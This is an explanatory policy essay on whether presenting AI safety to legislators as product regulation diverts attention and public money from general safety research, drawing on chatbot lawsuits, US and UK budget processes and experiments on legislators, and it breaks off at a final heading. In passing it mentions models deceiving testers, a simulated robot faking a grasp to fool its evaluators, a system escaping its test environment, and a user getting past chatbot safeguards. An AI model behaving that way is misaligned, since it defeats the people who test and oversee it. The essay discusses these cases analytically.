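# How framing AI safety to policymakers affects public funding and policy priorities

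## The claim, the terms and how public money is decided

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. Much of it is technical research funded by companies, charities and governments. It is also political, because researchers, campaign groups and bereaved families ask legislatures to pass laws, set up testing bodies and fund science. They have to explain the problem to people who are not specialists, and they can present AI as a set of products that injure customers, a matter of national security, or a scientific problem that nobody has yet solved for any advanced system.

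The claim is that describing AI as a product may help win laws against particular harms but, less visibly, draw money and attention away from research that would make all advanced systems safer. Leicht comes close to this claim in *AI Is Not A Product* when he warns that advocates have limited political capital and that product rules use it up. Whether the claim holds depends partly on how policymakers respond to descriptions and partly on how public budgets are set.

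### One case told three ways

*Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) describes *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the family of a 16-year-old who died is suing the company that makes ChatGPT. The family alleges that the system flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm content, some with over 90% confidence, but never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI contends that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The family argues in its complaint that those redirections were easy to bypass.

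An advocate who wants product rules would say that the company sold something defective. Republican senator Josh Hawley made this argument when he and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's press release, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, he compared a chatbot to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker. In line with that comparison, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. According to the National Law Review, their claims could include defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness).

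Before a defence or intelligence committee, the same advocate might instead stress that, on the family's account, a teenager got past the safeguards of a very widely used system. A hostile intelligence service, or someone who wants help with a weapon, could presumably do so too. The natural remedies then become government testing before release, security standards for AI companies and perhaps limits on foreign models. This security framing fits the case awkwardly, since the victim was a child and no state was involved, but an advocate might still choose it for an audience that cares about little besides national security.

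A third version starts from the fact that one part of the system flagged the messages as dangerous while another part kept replying. An advocate could present this as a symptom of a general problem: developers train models to follow rules, but they cannot yet guarantee that a model will follow them in every conversation. In this version, the remedy is research on how to shape, test and control what models do.

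These versions give different causes, and which is right is partly a factual question. Durbin complained that companies design chatbots "to protect their own bottom line", which implies that they could have done better and chose not to. The research version implies that they did not know how. The product version is fairly strong in the Raine case, because ending a session after repeated warnings requires no scientific advance. The research version fits better when, for example, a model deceives its testers, because there may be no known fix for a court to demand.

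### What the terms mean

The standard definition of *framing* in the study of politics and the media comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to pick out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them prominent in a text, to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A frame need not do all four.

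Entman thought that what a frame leaves out could matter as much as what it includes. In the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991, political leaders argued over whether to go to war at once or try sanctions first. Hardly any of them proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news and it gained few supporters. Similarly, a legislator who accepts the toy-car comparison may never think of a research programme, because nothing in the comparison suggests one.

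He also cautioned that a frame in a speech does not guarantee any influence on the audience, because listeners bring their own beliefs. In the most famous framing experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When one programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When the same outcome was described as 400 people dying, 22% did. This result should not raise expectations too far, because only the wording changed in the experiment, while the three versions of the chatbot case use different facts and propose different causes. A legislator who responds differently to them may be responding to different information.

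The *product-regulation frame* describes AI as a set of products whose specific harms governments should prevent through rules, standards or liability for makers and sellers. A *harm-specific measure* is a law, programme or grant aimed at one named harm, such as deepfakes, chatbots' effects on children or AI-assisted biological attack. One example is the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026.

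The frame and the measure often match, but not always. The AI LEAD Act is based on the product-regulation frame but covers harm from AI systems in general. A grant for defence against AI-designed pathogens is harm-specific, but its supporters would probably argue for it on national security grounds.

*General-purpose safety research* is research, not tied to one use or one harm, on understanding, testing, aligning and controlling advanced AI systems. ("Aligning" a system means getting it to pursue what its developers intend.) Some research has a specific aim but teaches scientists things they can apply more widely. For example, a government might pay scientists to find out whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The scientists must learn how to draw out everything the model can do, compare its help with what a person could find unaided, and check whether safeguards hold.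 They could use most of that to test for other dangers. Similarly, a grant to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm in long conversations would fund work on keeping a model to a rule under sustained pressure, which matters for many other rules. By contrast, research on verifying users' ages would protect children but teach very little about controlling a model.

Leicht argues that the abilities that make a model a good tutor are hard to separate from those that would make it useful to a criminal, which is a reason to expect many such cases. The workable rule is to classify money by its stated purpose, because budget documents record that, and to call any benefit the research has for a different purpose a *spillover*. Under this rule, both grants are harm-specific, with potentially large spillovers.

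*Displacement* is how much less spending or attention one thing gets than it otherwise would have, because another thing gained. Suppose general-purpose research would have grown from $10 million to $20 million, but a new programme on chatbots and children holds it to $15 million. Displacement is then $5 million, even though spending on general-purpose research rose by half. If that spending instead fell from $10 million to $8 million because the whole department took a one-fifth cut for unrelated reasons, there would be no displacement.

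A legislature's *agenda* is the limited set of problems it is seriously considering at a given time. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two public bodies test such models: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

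### How Congress decides

Some American federal spending, such as pensions, is paid automatically under permanent law. The rest is *discretionary*, meaning Congress sets it each year, and it includes research and the running costs of most agencies. Discretionary spending goes through two legislative stages, which Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a report from the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress.

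The first stage is *authorisation*, a law that creates or continues an agency or programme and defines what it may do. This law often suggests a sum, with the phrase "authorized to be appropriated", but provides no money. The second stage is *appropriation*, a separate law that lets an agency commit and spend funds. Congress may appropriate less than the authorised sum, or nothing, even if the authorising law sets a minimum. The agency keeps its legal duties but may lack the funds to carry them out. A bill that "authorises $50 million for AI safety" therefore only permits and recommends an appropriation of that amount.

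Congress can also appropriate money without a current authorisation. The requirement comes from the rules each chamber applies to its own debates, not from the Constitution, and the chambers can waive it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) linked $461 billion of appropriations for 2022 to 422 expired authorisations.

Appropriation follows a yearly cycle. The president sends Congress a budget request, and agencies justify their parts of it. Subcommittees in the House and Senate then draft twelve regular bills for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October. If Congress has not enacted them by then, it usually passes a temporary measure to keep agencies running.

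The subcommittees also write reports to accompany the bills, and this *report language* is a good place to look for small research programmes. Subcommittees can use it to tell an agency to spend a set part of its funds on a particular project, or to study a question and report back. Members of Congress can request such passages, and outside groups can suggest them to the committees, as *Appropriations Report Language* (Aherne, 2023) describes. Report language does not bind an agency as a statute does, but agencies generally comply because they must ask the same committees for money the next year, a reason the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Bills* states explicitly.

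Appropriations often come as lump sums for broad purposes, and agency officials decide how to divide them within the limits of the law and the committees' directions. They cannot move money from one account to another unless a law permits it. An agency head who becomes convinced that research on controlling AI is urgent may therefore be able to expand it within an existing research account, but cannot pay for it from an account for buildings.

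### How the United Kingdom decides

British ministers have much tighter control over public spending. Under House of Commons rules, only the government can propose it, so an ordinary member cannot amend a bill to add a research fund. A bill that would create new spending needs a *money resolution*, which a minister must move. Like an American authorisation, the resolution permits spending but does not provide the money.

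The Treasury and the other departments make the main decisions in the *spending review*, a negotiation that sets each department's spending limits, usually for several years. The *Budget*, which the Chancellor of the Exchequer presents to Parliament, deals chiefly with taxes and borrowing but can also raise or lower the spending totals. Each department then decides how to spend the money within its limits. The important department for AI is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses AISI and funds UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. Parliament votes on the government's spending plans every year but almost never changes them.

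An advocate in London who wants research money therefore has to convince ministers and officials, preferably before a spending review, while an advocate in Washington can approach many more decision-makers. Both governments can fund this work without a new law on AI. The British government set up AISI in 2023 without an act of Parliament, and the US Department of Commerce set up CAISI's predecessor without a statute specifically creating it.

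### Why a law on companies may contain no research money

Regulation mostly places costs on companies, which must redesign a product, label it or report on it. The state pays for enforcement, which sometimes costs very little. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB 26-1263* (2026), a bill on conversational AI services, would require operators to estimate users' ages, adopt protocols on suicide and file annual reports. The state's fiscal analysis of July 2026 projected that the bill would require no state spending, additional staff or appropriation. A law that lets victims sue requires even less from an agency, because private lawyers and the courts do most of the enforcement.

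When a regulator needs money to carry out a bill, it comes separately from the bill. CBO's *S. 836* (2026), a cost estimate for a federal bill on the online privacy of minors, expected the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, to spend money on supervision and enforcement, but that spending would depend on a later appropriation. The bill would also direct the commission and Congress's auditors to study the online privacy of some minors, a kind of research tied to the harm that prompted the bill.

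The absence of research money from such a law is weak evidence of displacement. The Judiciary Committee, which approved the GUARD Act, does not write science budgets, and nobody would have expected a chatbot bill to fund general research. Companies may also respond to liability by doing more safety research of their own, as Durbin and Hawley's supporters hope, but that research would not appear in public budgets.

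### The four links

The claim that the product-regulation frame draws resources away from general-purpose safety research is a chain of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The frame changes what policymakers attend to.
2. Attention changes which laws pass.
3. Laws and attention change budgets.
4. General research receives less than it would have.

An experiment can test the first link by showing legislators different descriptions of the same problem. Even so, attention to one problem does not necessarily crowd out another. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that, on a single day, a House Democrat floated a draft bill to make suing AI developers easier and a senior Senate Democrat released a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks. Testing the second link requires a record of which bills passed and failed, with some account of why. Testing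 the third requires tracking appropriations and departmental allocations, not just authorised sums. The fourth is the hardest to test because it requires estimating what general research would have received under a different frame.

Writers on AI policy often move from one link to another without saying so. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) adopt a definition in which shared visions of a technology actively shape "institutional agendas, funding priorities, and regulatory pathways". Their evidence is a close reading of three texts: one by a research institute that warns of human extinction, one by a technology investor who opposes regulation, and one by a group concerned with present injustices. Such a reading can show which remedies go with which story, but not that a budget changed. They conclude only that the narratives "have the potential" to enter policymaking,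 which is a more modest claim than their definition makes.

Evidence for an early link does not establish a later one. Someone who gives each of the four links an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 41% (0.8⁴). Evidence of a funding shortfall at the end of the chain does not establish the earlier links either. General research may lose money because a government is cutting all science or because a new minister has other priorities. In either case, describing AI differently might not have changed the budget.

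## Why a product-regulation frame might or might not draw resources from general research

Critics of the product-regulation frame mostly argue that it leads to bad law, and they write little about research budgets. Anyone who wants to show that the frame diverts research money therefore has to borrow arguments made for other purposes.

### What the critics claim

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment according to Big Think, objects first that product law counts harms but has no way to weigh benefits against them. A company that loses a liability case gets no credit for the people its system helped. Meanwhile, each interest group considers only how AI affects its own field. Unions ask for rules on jobs, biosecurity specialists ask for rules on pathogens, and every request appeals to some politician. Leicht expects the result to be a patchwork of rules that burdens general-purpose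 systems until a backlash removes it, along with its useful protections.

He also thinks that product rules fail to address some of the worst dangers. They usually apply when a company releases something, so they do not cover *internal deployment*, in which a developer runs a powerful model inside its own business. They also miss harms that build up across many products. If smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health, no review of a single phone or app would have prevented it.

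Leicht fears that product rules will either pass and hold back a useful technology, or fail after using up the political goodwill and ideas that advocates needed for something better. He never claims that these rules shrink research budgets. The alternatives he has in mind are mostly other policies, such as transparency requirements, rules for AI companies as organisations, and control over who has data, computing power and models, though he adds that policymakers may have to return to the problem of aligning and controlling AI systems.

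Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts argued more narrowly, in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), that a common type of proposal is unreliable for advanced AI. Under such proposals, a developer builds a system, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. Korzekwa gave two reasons. First, nobody can yet check a finished system reliably. For example, a simulated robot trained to grasp an object instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Second, a capable system could do serious damage before the developer decides whether to release it, for instance by getting out of its test environment. Korzekwa allowed that product-style rules might work well in combination with others, especially early on.

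Korzekwa's first reason comes closest to a claim about research. If nobody can verify that a system is safe, a law that requires verification depends on science that does not exist. A legislature might respond by funding the science, or it might pass the law and assume the science will follow. Korzekwa does not discuss which is more likely.

The second reason applies to some kinds of product law more than others. Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, defends negligence law, with qualifications, as the main basis for holding companies liable for how they both develop and release foundation models (large models adaptable to many uses). Courts could then examine carelessness during development, although usually only after somebody had been hurt.

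Nobody appears to have published evidence that product rules take public money from general-purpose safety research. Some people in online discussions of AI risk worry that those who see a near-term harm as the real problem will draw funding and talent away from alignment, but they offer no figures and do not single out government budgets.

### How diversion could work

The first premise is that a government's leaders can take up only a few major questions at once, though it can leave many other problems to specialists. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner built a theory of policy change on this. Policy on a subject may barely change for years, then change a great deal when leaders turn to it. If Congress has room for one AI bill in a session, a chatbot bill might take the place of a research bill.

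This theory leaves open whether the two bills compete. When leaders turn to a subject, they may take up several related proposals together, and a research programme that could not pass on its own might pass alongside a popular bill on children. That depends largely on whether legislators see research as part of the same problem.

John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the American government's agenda, distinguished conditions, which people put up with, from problems, which they think somebody should do something about. Deborah Stone argued that people turn conditions into problems partly by telling a story about causes. A story in which a company knew of a danger and sold the product anyway has a culprit and a fairly obvious remedy. The claim that no developer knows how to make AI systems reliable has no clear culprit, so it is harder for a legislator to act on.

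Practical guidance can have the same effect. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from LawAI, advises policymakers to begin by asking which harm a measure is meant to address. This is sensible advice for drafting a rule, but a policymaker who starts from a list of harms may struggle to find a place for research whose benefits are spread across all of them and across harms nobody has yet seen.

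How a problem is defined also affects who handles it. Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, argue that the problem definition behind the EU AI Act is mainly conceptual and serves to establish jurisdiction. In Congress, bills go to committees according to their subject. A liability bill goes to the Judiciary committees, whose usual tools are lawsuits and penalties. The House Science Committee, which oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where CAISI is housed, may never consider it.

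Committees also set their own calendars, though, so the time the Judiciary Committee spends on chatbots doesn't reduce the time the Science Committee has for research. Congress also funds the Federal Trade Commission and the standards institute through different appropriations bills. The two topics should compete more for time in the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles both consumer protection and science, and in floor debate.

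The last premise is that companies will not replace any public research that is lost. Economists have long treated basic research as a *public good* because anyone can use a published result, including those who paid nothing for it. Suppose a method for detecting deception in any model would cost $10 million and be worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $20 million, but no developer would gain enough to pay for it alone. A law on chatbots and children gives each company a reason to pay for research on how chatbots harm children. It makes companies willing to pay more for the general method only to the extent that the method helps them comply.

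### When a weak rule makes products less safe

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a formal model to argue that rules on particular uses can reduce companies' own safety work. In it, a *generalist* company builds a general-purpose AI model, and a *specialist* company adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, which then agree on how to share the revenue. The generalist then brings the technology to some level of safety, and the specialist decides whether to raise it further. If either company pulls out, both get nothing.

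In the simplest version, safety is a single number and safer products earn more. Call the level the generalist reaches β₀, the final level β₁ and the generalist's share of revenue δ. With the other constants set to 1, the payoffs are:

- Generalist: δβ₁ − β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms are costs, which rise faster as a company adds more safety.

Suppose the companies split revenue equally. With no rule, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. Now the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, slightly below the product's current safety level. Because the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever the generalist does, the generalist can add nothing and still collect half the revenue. The product's safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The generalist's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the specialist's drops to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it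 in the market.

The loss can be larger. With the same numbers, a minimum just above 0.375 would lower safety by a quarter, to about that level. If the minimum is below 0.375, the generalist does better by carrying on as before, and a minimum of 0.5 or more cannot backfire. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, some weak minimum backfires whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue.

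Setting requirements for both companies can reverse the result. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, the final level of safety doubles from 0.5 to 1, and each company's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each company wanted the other to invest more but couldn't trust it to do so without a rule. The researchers also solved 49,686 games in which companies chose performance as well as safety. In some of these games, regulation also backfired when the minimum was weak and fell mainly on the specialist.

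This model contains no public research budget, so it cannot show that government money shifts away from general research. It also fits the main chatbot cases poorly. OpenAI both builds the AI model and runs ChatGPT, so there is no separate generalist to cut back. A toy company that puts another firm's AI model inside a doll would fit better. Even then, the paper's model assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves undone, which a toy company probably could not do if the AI model were deceptive.

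### The case against diversion

Many specialists in AI law think that rules should start from uses and harms. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that a hiring tool and a credit-scoring tool raise similar fairness concerns, so one law can reasonably cover both. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories and check computer code, and the possible harms of these uses have little in common. The uses share technical features of the model, such as the computing power used to train it. They argue that rules based on such features end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

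Companies can also get around technical rules. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry comparable or greater risks. Wang and colleagues would therefore use technical rules only when rules on uses are impractical, the benefits outweigh the harms, and the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. They think catastrophic harm from general-purpose AI may meet these conditions.

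Their position is compatible with generous research funding and with the backfiring result, which concerns weak rules that fall mainly on specialists. But it suggests that money is sometimes better spent on work that targets specific harms. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory equipment, so a government might reduce the risk more cheaply by screening orders for those materials than by studying models.

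Rules may even increase demand for general research. An article in Lawfare proposes treating AI somewhat like medicines, with strict government review before sale and liability afterwards. An agency would need good tests to carry out such a review, and few exist. Wang and colleagues explain that evaluators of a system built for one task know what it should do and which inputs to expect, and can repeat one another's results. With a general-purpose model, they lose all three advantages. A regulator enforcing a rule on chatbots and self-harm would soon run into this problem and might ask for money to solve it.

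Regulation could also make existing safety research more effective. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases P(doom)* argues that if governance is weak, more research could put the most reckless laboratory in front, because cautious laboratories slow down to adopt safety methods that reckless ones ignore. The argument assumes that safety methods slow a laboratory down, which is not always true, since a more reliable model may be easier to sell.

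The demand for measurement may not lead to good science. Leicht's *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy* warns of "structural incentives favouring less helpful evals" (*evals* are tests of a model's abilities and risks). A company that needs a certificate has reason to choose a cheap test that it will pass. Badly designed rules can also hinder researchers. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing could weigh most heavily on organisations with few resources and impede useful safety research. That would harm general research even if public funding stayed the same.

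Governments do not have to pay for all of the tools themselves. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) noted that governments have limited funds for new regulatory methods and proposed markets in which private regulators would compete to supply oversight. Requiring companies to buy these services could bring private money into measurement, but the companies would still have little reason to fund knowledge that benefits their competitors.

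### Allies or rivals

Advocates often ask for rules and research together. *Policymaking in the Pause*, a report from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, recommends liability for AI-caused harms, compulsory audits and more funding for technical safety research. A parent who comes to Congress because of a chatbot may help win votes for the research funding as well as the rules.

Some researchers who work on present harms, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of Wang's co-authors, have made the opposite accusation, that the safety community distracts policymakers with speculative risks. A member of that community replied in Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* that both camps had supported the EU AI Act and the US executive order on AI, and that their common opponent was industry lobbying. If that is right, a stronger campaign against either set of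 harms could help the campaign against the other.

Worry about one AI risk may also reinforce worry about others. Someone who learns that a chatbot encouraged a suicide won't necessarily worry less about models that could help make weapons. Survey experiments have tested the reverse, whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. But solving one problem may not help equally with the other. A method that made advanced systems reliably follow their developers' intentions would reduce many present harms, whereas a filter against one present harm may do little for the general problem, and legislators who vote for the filter may feel that they have dealt with AI.

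Research funding may also be easier to win politically than regulation. The forum post *Should you increase AI alignment funding or increase AI* puts spending on AI safety at $100 million to $200 million a year. It includes a guess that regulation strict enough to double the time available for alignment would cost companies about $5 trillion. These numbers are old and rough, and a chatbot law would cost far less than such a delay. But they suggest that companies have little reason to fight a research budget, so advocates might be able to win one without using much of the political capital Leicht worries about.

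### Whether general research deserves the money

Some people would not mind much if product regulation drew resources from general research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change society much as earlier technologies did. Their main approach to catastrophic risks is resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, and they think drastic measures to control a future superintelligence would make matters worse. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal, which presumably requires research, though that research might be more about how people use AI than how to align it.

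A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, notes that their essay's argument does not rule out laws against particular present harms, such as deepfakes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* goes further and makes preventing actual harms the central aim of risk management. It treats even well-run model evaluations as insufficient alone, partly because much of the necessary expertise lies outside AI companies. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) suggests that AI safety could save time by building on decades of lessons from product and online safety.

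A stronger objection is that the research frame can delay protection. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how companies use technical safety work to influence the law. Companies call evaluations rigorous, which supports relying on voluntary promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. They also call the science of evaluation immature, which supports doing more research before setting binding rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the second argument about a California safety bill in 2024, calling the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

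Yew and Judge add that government testing bodies may make this arrangement more credible without making it stricter. The UK institute often does not publish its results or disclose whether companies acted on them. Yew and Judge do not argue that evaluations or alignment methods are useless, and a company can sincerely believe that a field is immature. Korzekwa, who wanted stronger policy, believed much the same about testing. But if an advocate tells legislators that AI safety is an unsolved scientific problem, they may decide to wait for the science, and the delay would harm children who use chatbots.

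### Measuring displacement

The *displacement rate* can be used to compare cases. It is the amount by which general research spending falls below the level expected without a new measure, divided by the new harm-specific spending.

Suppose a government would have spent $20 million on general research, but it creates a $30 million programme on chatbots and children and gives general research $14 million. The rate is (20 − 14) ÷ 30, or 0.2, meaning that each dollar for the chatbot programme displaced 20 cents of general research, although total spending rose from an expected $20 million to $44 million. If general research had instead received $23 million, the rate would be −0.1, meaning that funding for the two rose together.

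Most of the difficulty lies in estimating the $20 million that general research would otherwise have received, because nobody can observe it. The same budget gives a displacement rate of about 0.07 if that figure is $16 million and 0.4 if it is $26 million. Two analysts could therefore agree on what the government spent and still differ sixfold in their estimates of displacement.

The displacement rate also leaves out spillovers from harm-specific work to general safety. If a fifth of the work in the chatbot programme were as useful for general safety as ordinary general research, it would contribute the equivalent of $6 million, exactly what general research lost. General safety knowledge gains overall when the share of harm-specific work that spills over exceeds the displacement rate. A programme on keeping models to their rules under pressure might easily meet that condition, while one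 on checking users' ages probably would not.

### When the new measure costs the state nothing

Many product rules involve no new public spending, so no new programme competes with general research for funds. Apart from any small effect on tax revenue, such a rule can reduce public research only by changing what officials and legislators do. One can still ask how many dollars general research lost, but the loss per dollar of new spending is undefined because the new spending is zero.

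Policymakers who see AI safety as product regulation might give research less attention. A minister who has just announced a law on chatbots may see no need to raise AI again in the next spending review, and a member of Congress may use her one request for report language to address enforcement instead of research. Budget documents will not show this loss, because nobody will have proposed the research programme.

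A product-regulation frame can also draw staff time away from general research. Suppose a testing institute has 40 scientists, each costing $250,000 a year, and a new law requires it to write guidance on companion chatbots without giving it more money. If eight scientists move from general research to the guidance, the institute does $2 million less general research a year, but an analyst who looked only at appropriations would miss the change because the budget stays at $10 million.

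A law or a minister can also change what work an agency is supposed to do. An institute told to concentrate on a list of named harms may drop a project on deception because the project no longer fits, even if the institute has the money and staff for it. The change can also help general research if it requires the agency to find out why safeguards fail.

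## Experiments on legislators and the public

Researchers can test whether a frame changes what policymakers attend to by randomly assigning legislators to see different descriptions of the same issue. If the groups are large, they should be alike in other respects, so any difference in their behaviour probably comes from the description. Few researchers have run such experiments on officeholders, and the main one about AI dates from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release.

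### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of more than 7,300 US state legislators. They wrote six versions. Some told a story, some gave neutral facts with a fact sheet, and the control versions described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two frames, one about economic and geopolitical competition and one about ethics and society.

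Schiff and Schiff write in a shorter account for the London School of Economics that one of the stories was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material or registered for or attended the webinar.

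Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34% (30% in the shorter account). The researchers concluded that stories work as well as expert information. This surprised them because many people assume that legislators mostly need technical help with a technical subject.

These are relative increases, so they can sound larger than they are. If 5 in every 100 offices engaged with a control email, a 28% increase would bring that to 6.4 and a 34% increase to 6.7, which is one or two more offices for every 100 emails. A click also takes only a few seconds and may have come from a staff member rather than the legislator.

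The comparison of frames is more relevant to the claim about product regulation. The ethical and economic frames did equally well among both Republicans and Democrats. The Williams story in the ethical frame is close to a product story, since it has a faulty tool and a named victim. If such stories had a large built-in advantage in getting legislators' attention, the ethical frame should have done better than the economic one.

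Two frames can attract the same number of clicks and still lead to different policies. A legislator who reads about Williams may want to restrict what the police can buy, while one who reads about China may want to pay for research. Schiff and Schiff measured how much attention each frame got but not what legislators wanted to do afterwards, and the diversion claim is mostly about where that attention goes.

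They also found more engagement in professional legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI policy. The finding about experience is a reason to expect weaker effects today, because many more states have since debated AI bills and their legislators have had time to form opinions.

### Briefings on bills

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, used an outcome closer to lawmaking. He ran his experiment in the lower house of an unnamed American state. A staff member of the bipartisan Veterans Caucus privately briefed 76 legislators on bills about military veterans. Zelizer chose four of the sixteen bills at random for each legislator. The briefings covered the problem each bill addressed, its cost and how it would change the law, but did not recommend a vote.

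He then checked which bills each legislator cosponsored, or publicly signed on to support. *Legislating while Learning* (2018), his dissertation, reports that legislators cosponsored 8.1% of the bills on which they had no briefing and 13.5% of those on which they did. The difference is 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 9.6, so the true effect could be quite small or nearly twice the estimate.

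The briefings apparently did more than remind legislators that a bill existed. Their effect was about as large for bills that reached a vote of the whole chamber, which every legislator presumably knew about, as for other bills. Information also seems to have reduced support in one case, where legislators briefed on a bill with a serious drafting error were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it. This finding deserves less weight than the main result because it comes from one bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards.

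Most of the gain in cosponsorship came from legislators who already tended to support the same bills as the sponsor. A briefing raised the cosponsorship rate from 5.1% to 10.7% among legislators with an average record of agreement with the sponsor, but made little difference among those who rarely agreed. If the same holds for general-purpose safety research, a good briefing will mostly win over members who were already inclined to fund science or worry about AI.

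Zelizer's numbers can also illustrate how an experiment might fail to detect displacement. With 76 legislators and 16 bills, there were 1,216 chances to cosponsor. Legislators took 41 of the 304 chances with a briefing (13.5%) and 74 of the 912 without one (8.1%). This gap could have arisen even if each legislator had a fixed number of signatures to give and the briefings only moved them from one bill to another. In that case, legislators would have taken the same 115 chances, or 9.5%, without any briefings. The briefings would have raised the rate for some bills and lowered it for the others.

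The gap alone therefore cannot show whether total support grew. Zelizer found little evidence that a briefing on one bill affected support for another, which suggests that most of the extra support was new. But legislators can usually cosponsor many bills, and all of these bills helped the same popular group. Neither condition holds when legislators choose between a chatbot programme and a general research programme within a fixed budget.

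Ten of the sixteen veterans' bills never reached a vote of the whole chamber, typically because of their cost. One would have stopped military training courses from counting towards a limit on scholarships, at a cost of just over $200,000 a year. Zelizer thinks this cost is probably why the bill failed, since few politicians gain from opposing scholarships for future officers. An advocate could likewise win many cosponsors for a research programme and still lose it because of its cost.

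The loss of a legislative committee may have mattered more than the briefings did. Before the experiment, the state had abolished a joint committee on veterans' affairs as part of a wider reorganisation. The share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored then fell from 12.5% to 4.7%, with no similar fall for other bills. This comparison was not experimental, and something else may have changed at the same time, but it is some evidence that legislators lose interest in a subject when no committee is responsible for explaining it to them.

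### Research evidence and Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tracked whether politicians adopted a policy. The study included 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on research about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. In one earlier experiment in Peru, simple letters of this kind had raised compliance by 10%.

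Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their municipality sent reminders. In the control group, 32% did, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, the increase was about 3.8 points, or some 33 extra municipalities from 881 invitations. That is a good result for a short talk, and few other experiments have tracked politicians for so long.

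However, the policy was very easy to adopt, because the letters cost little, bring in revenue and offend almost nobody. A Brazilian mayor also has considerable power to act alone, while a member of Congress who becomes convinced that AI safety research matters has one vote out of 435 in the House or 100 in the Senate.

Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the letters might have crowded out some other useful policy. They checked one alternative, financial incentives for paying tax on time, and found that the session had no effect on their use. They ran this check to show that mayors had learned about letters in particular and had not simply become more interested in tax. The result is also mild evidence against crowding out, although a busy finance office could have dropped many other things.

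In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials could buy the results of studies on early childhood programmes. They could pay with tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most changed their beliefs after seeing a result, but about a quarter did not. Officials gave more weight to larger studies.

This shows real interest in evidence, but the officials were giving up their own tickets, not their towns' money. The researchers caution that an official who would give up a chance of a holiday to read a study might still be unwilling or unable to spend public money on the programme. Similarly, a minister who responds enthusiastically to an AI safety advocate in a meeting may not go on to fund the work.

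### Whether one worry pushes out another

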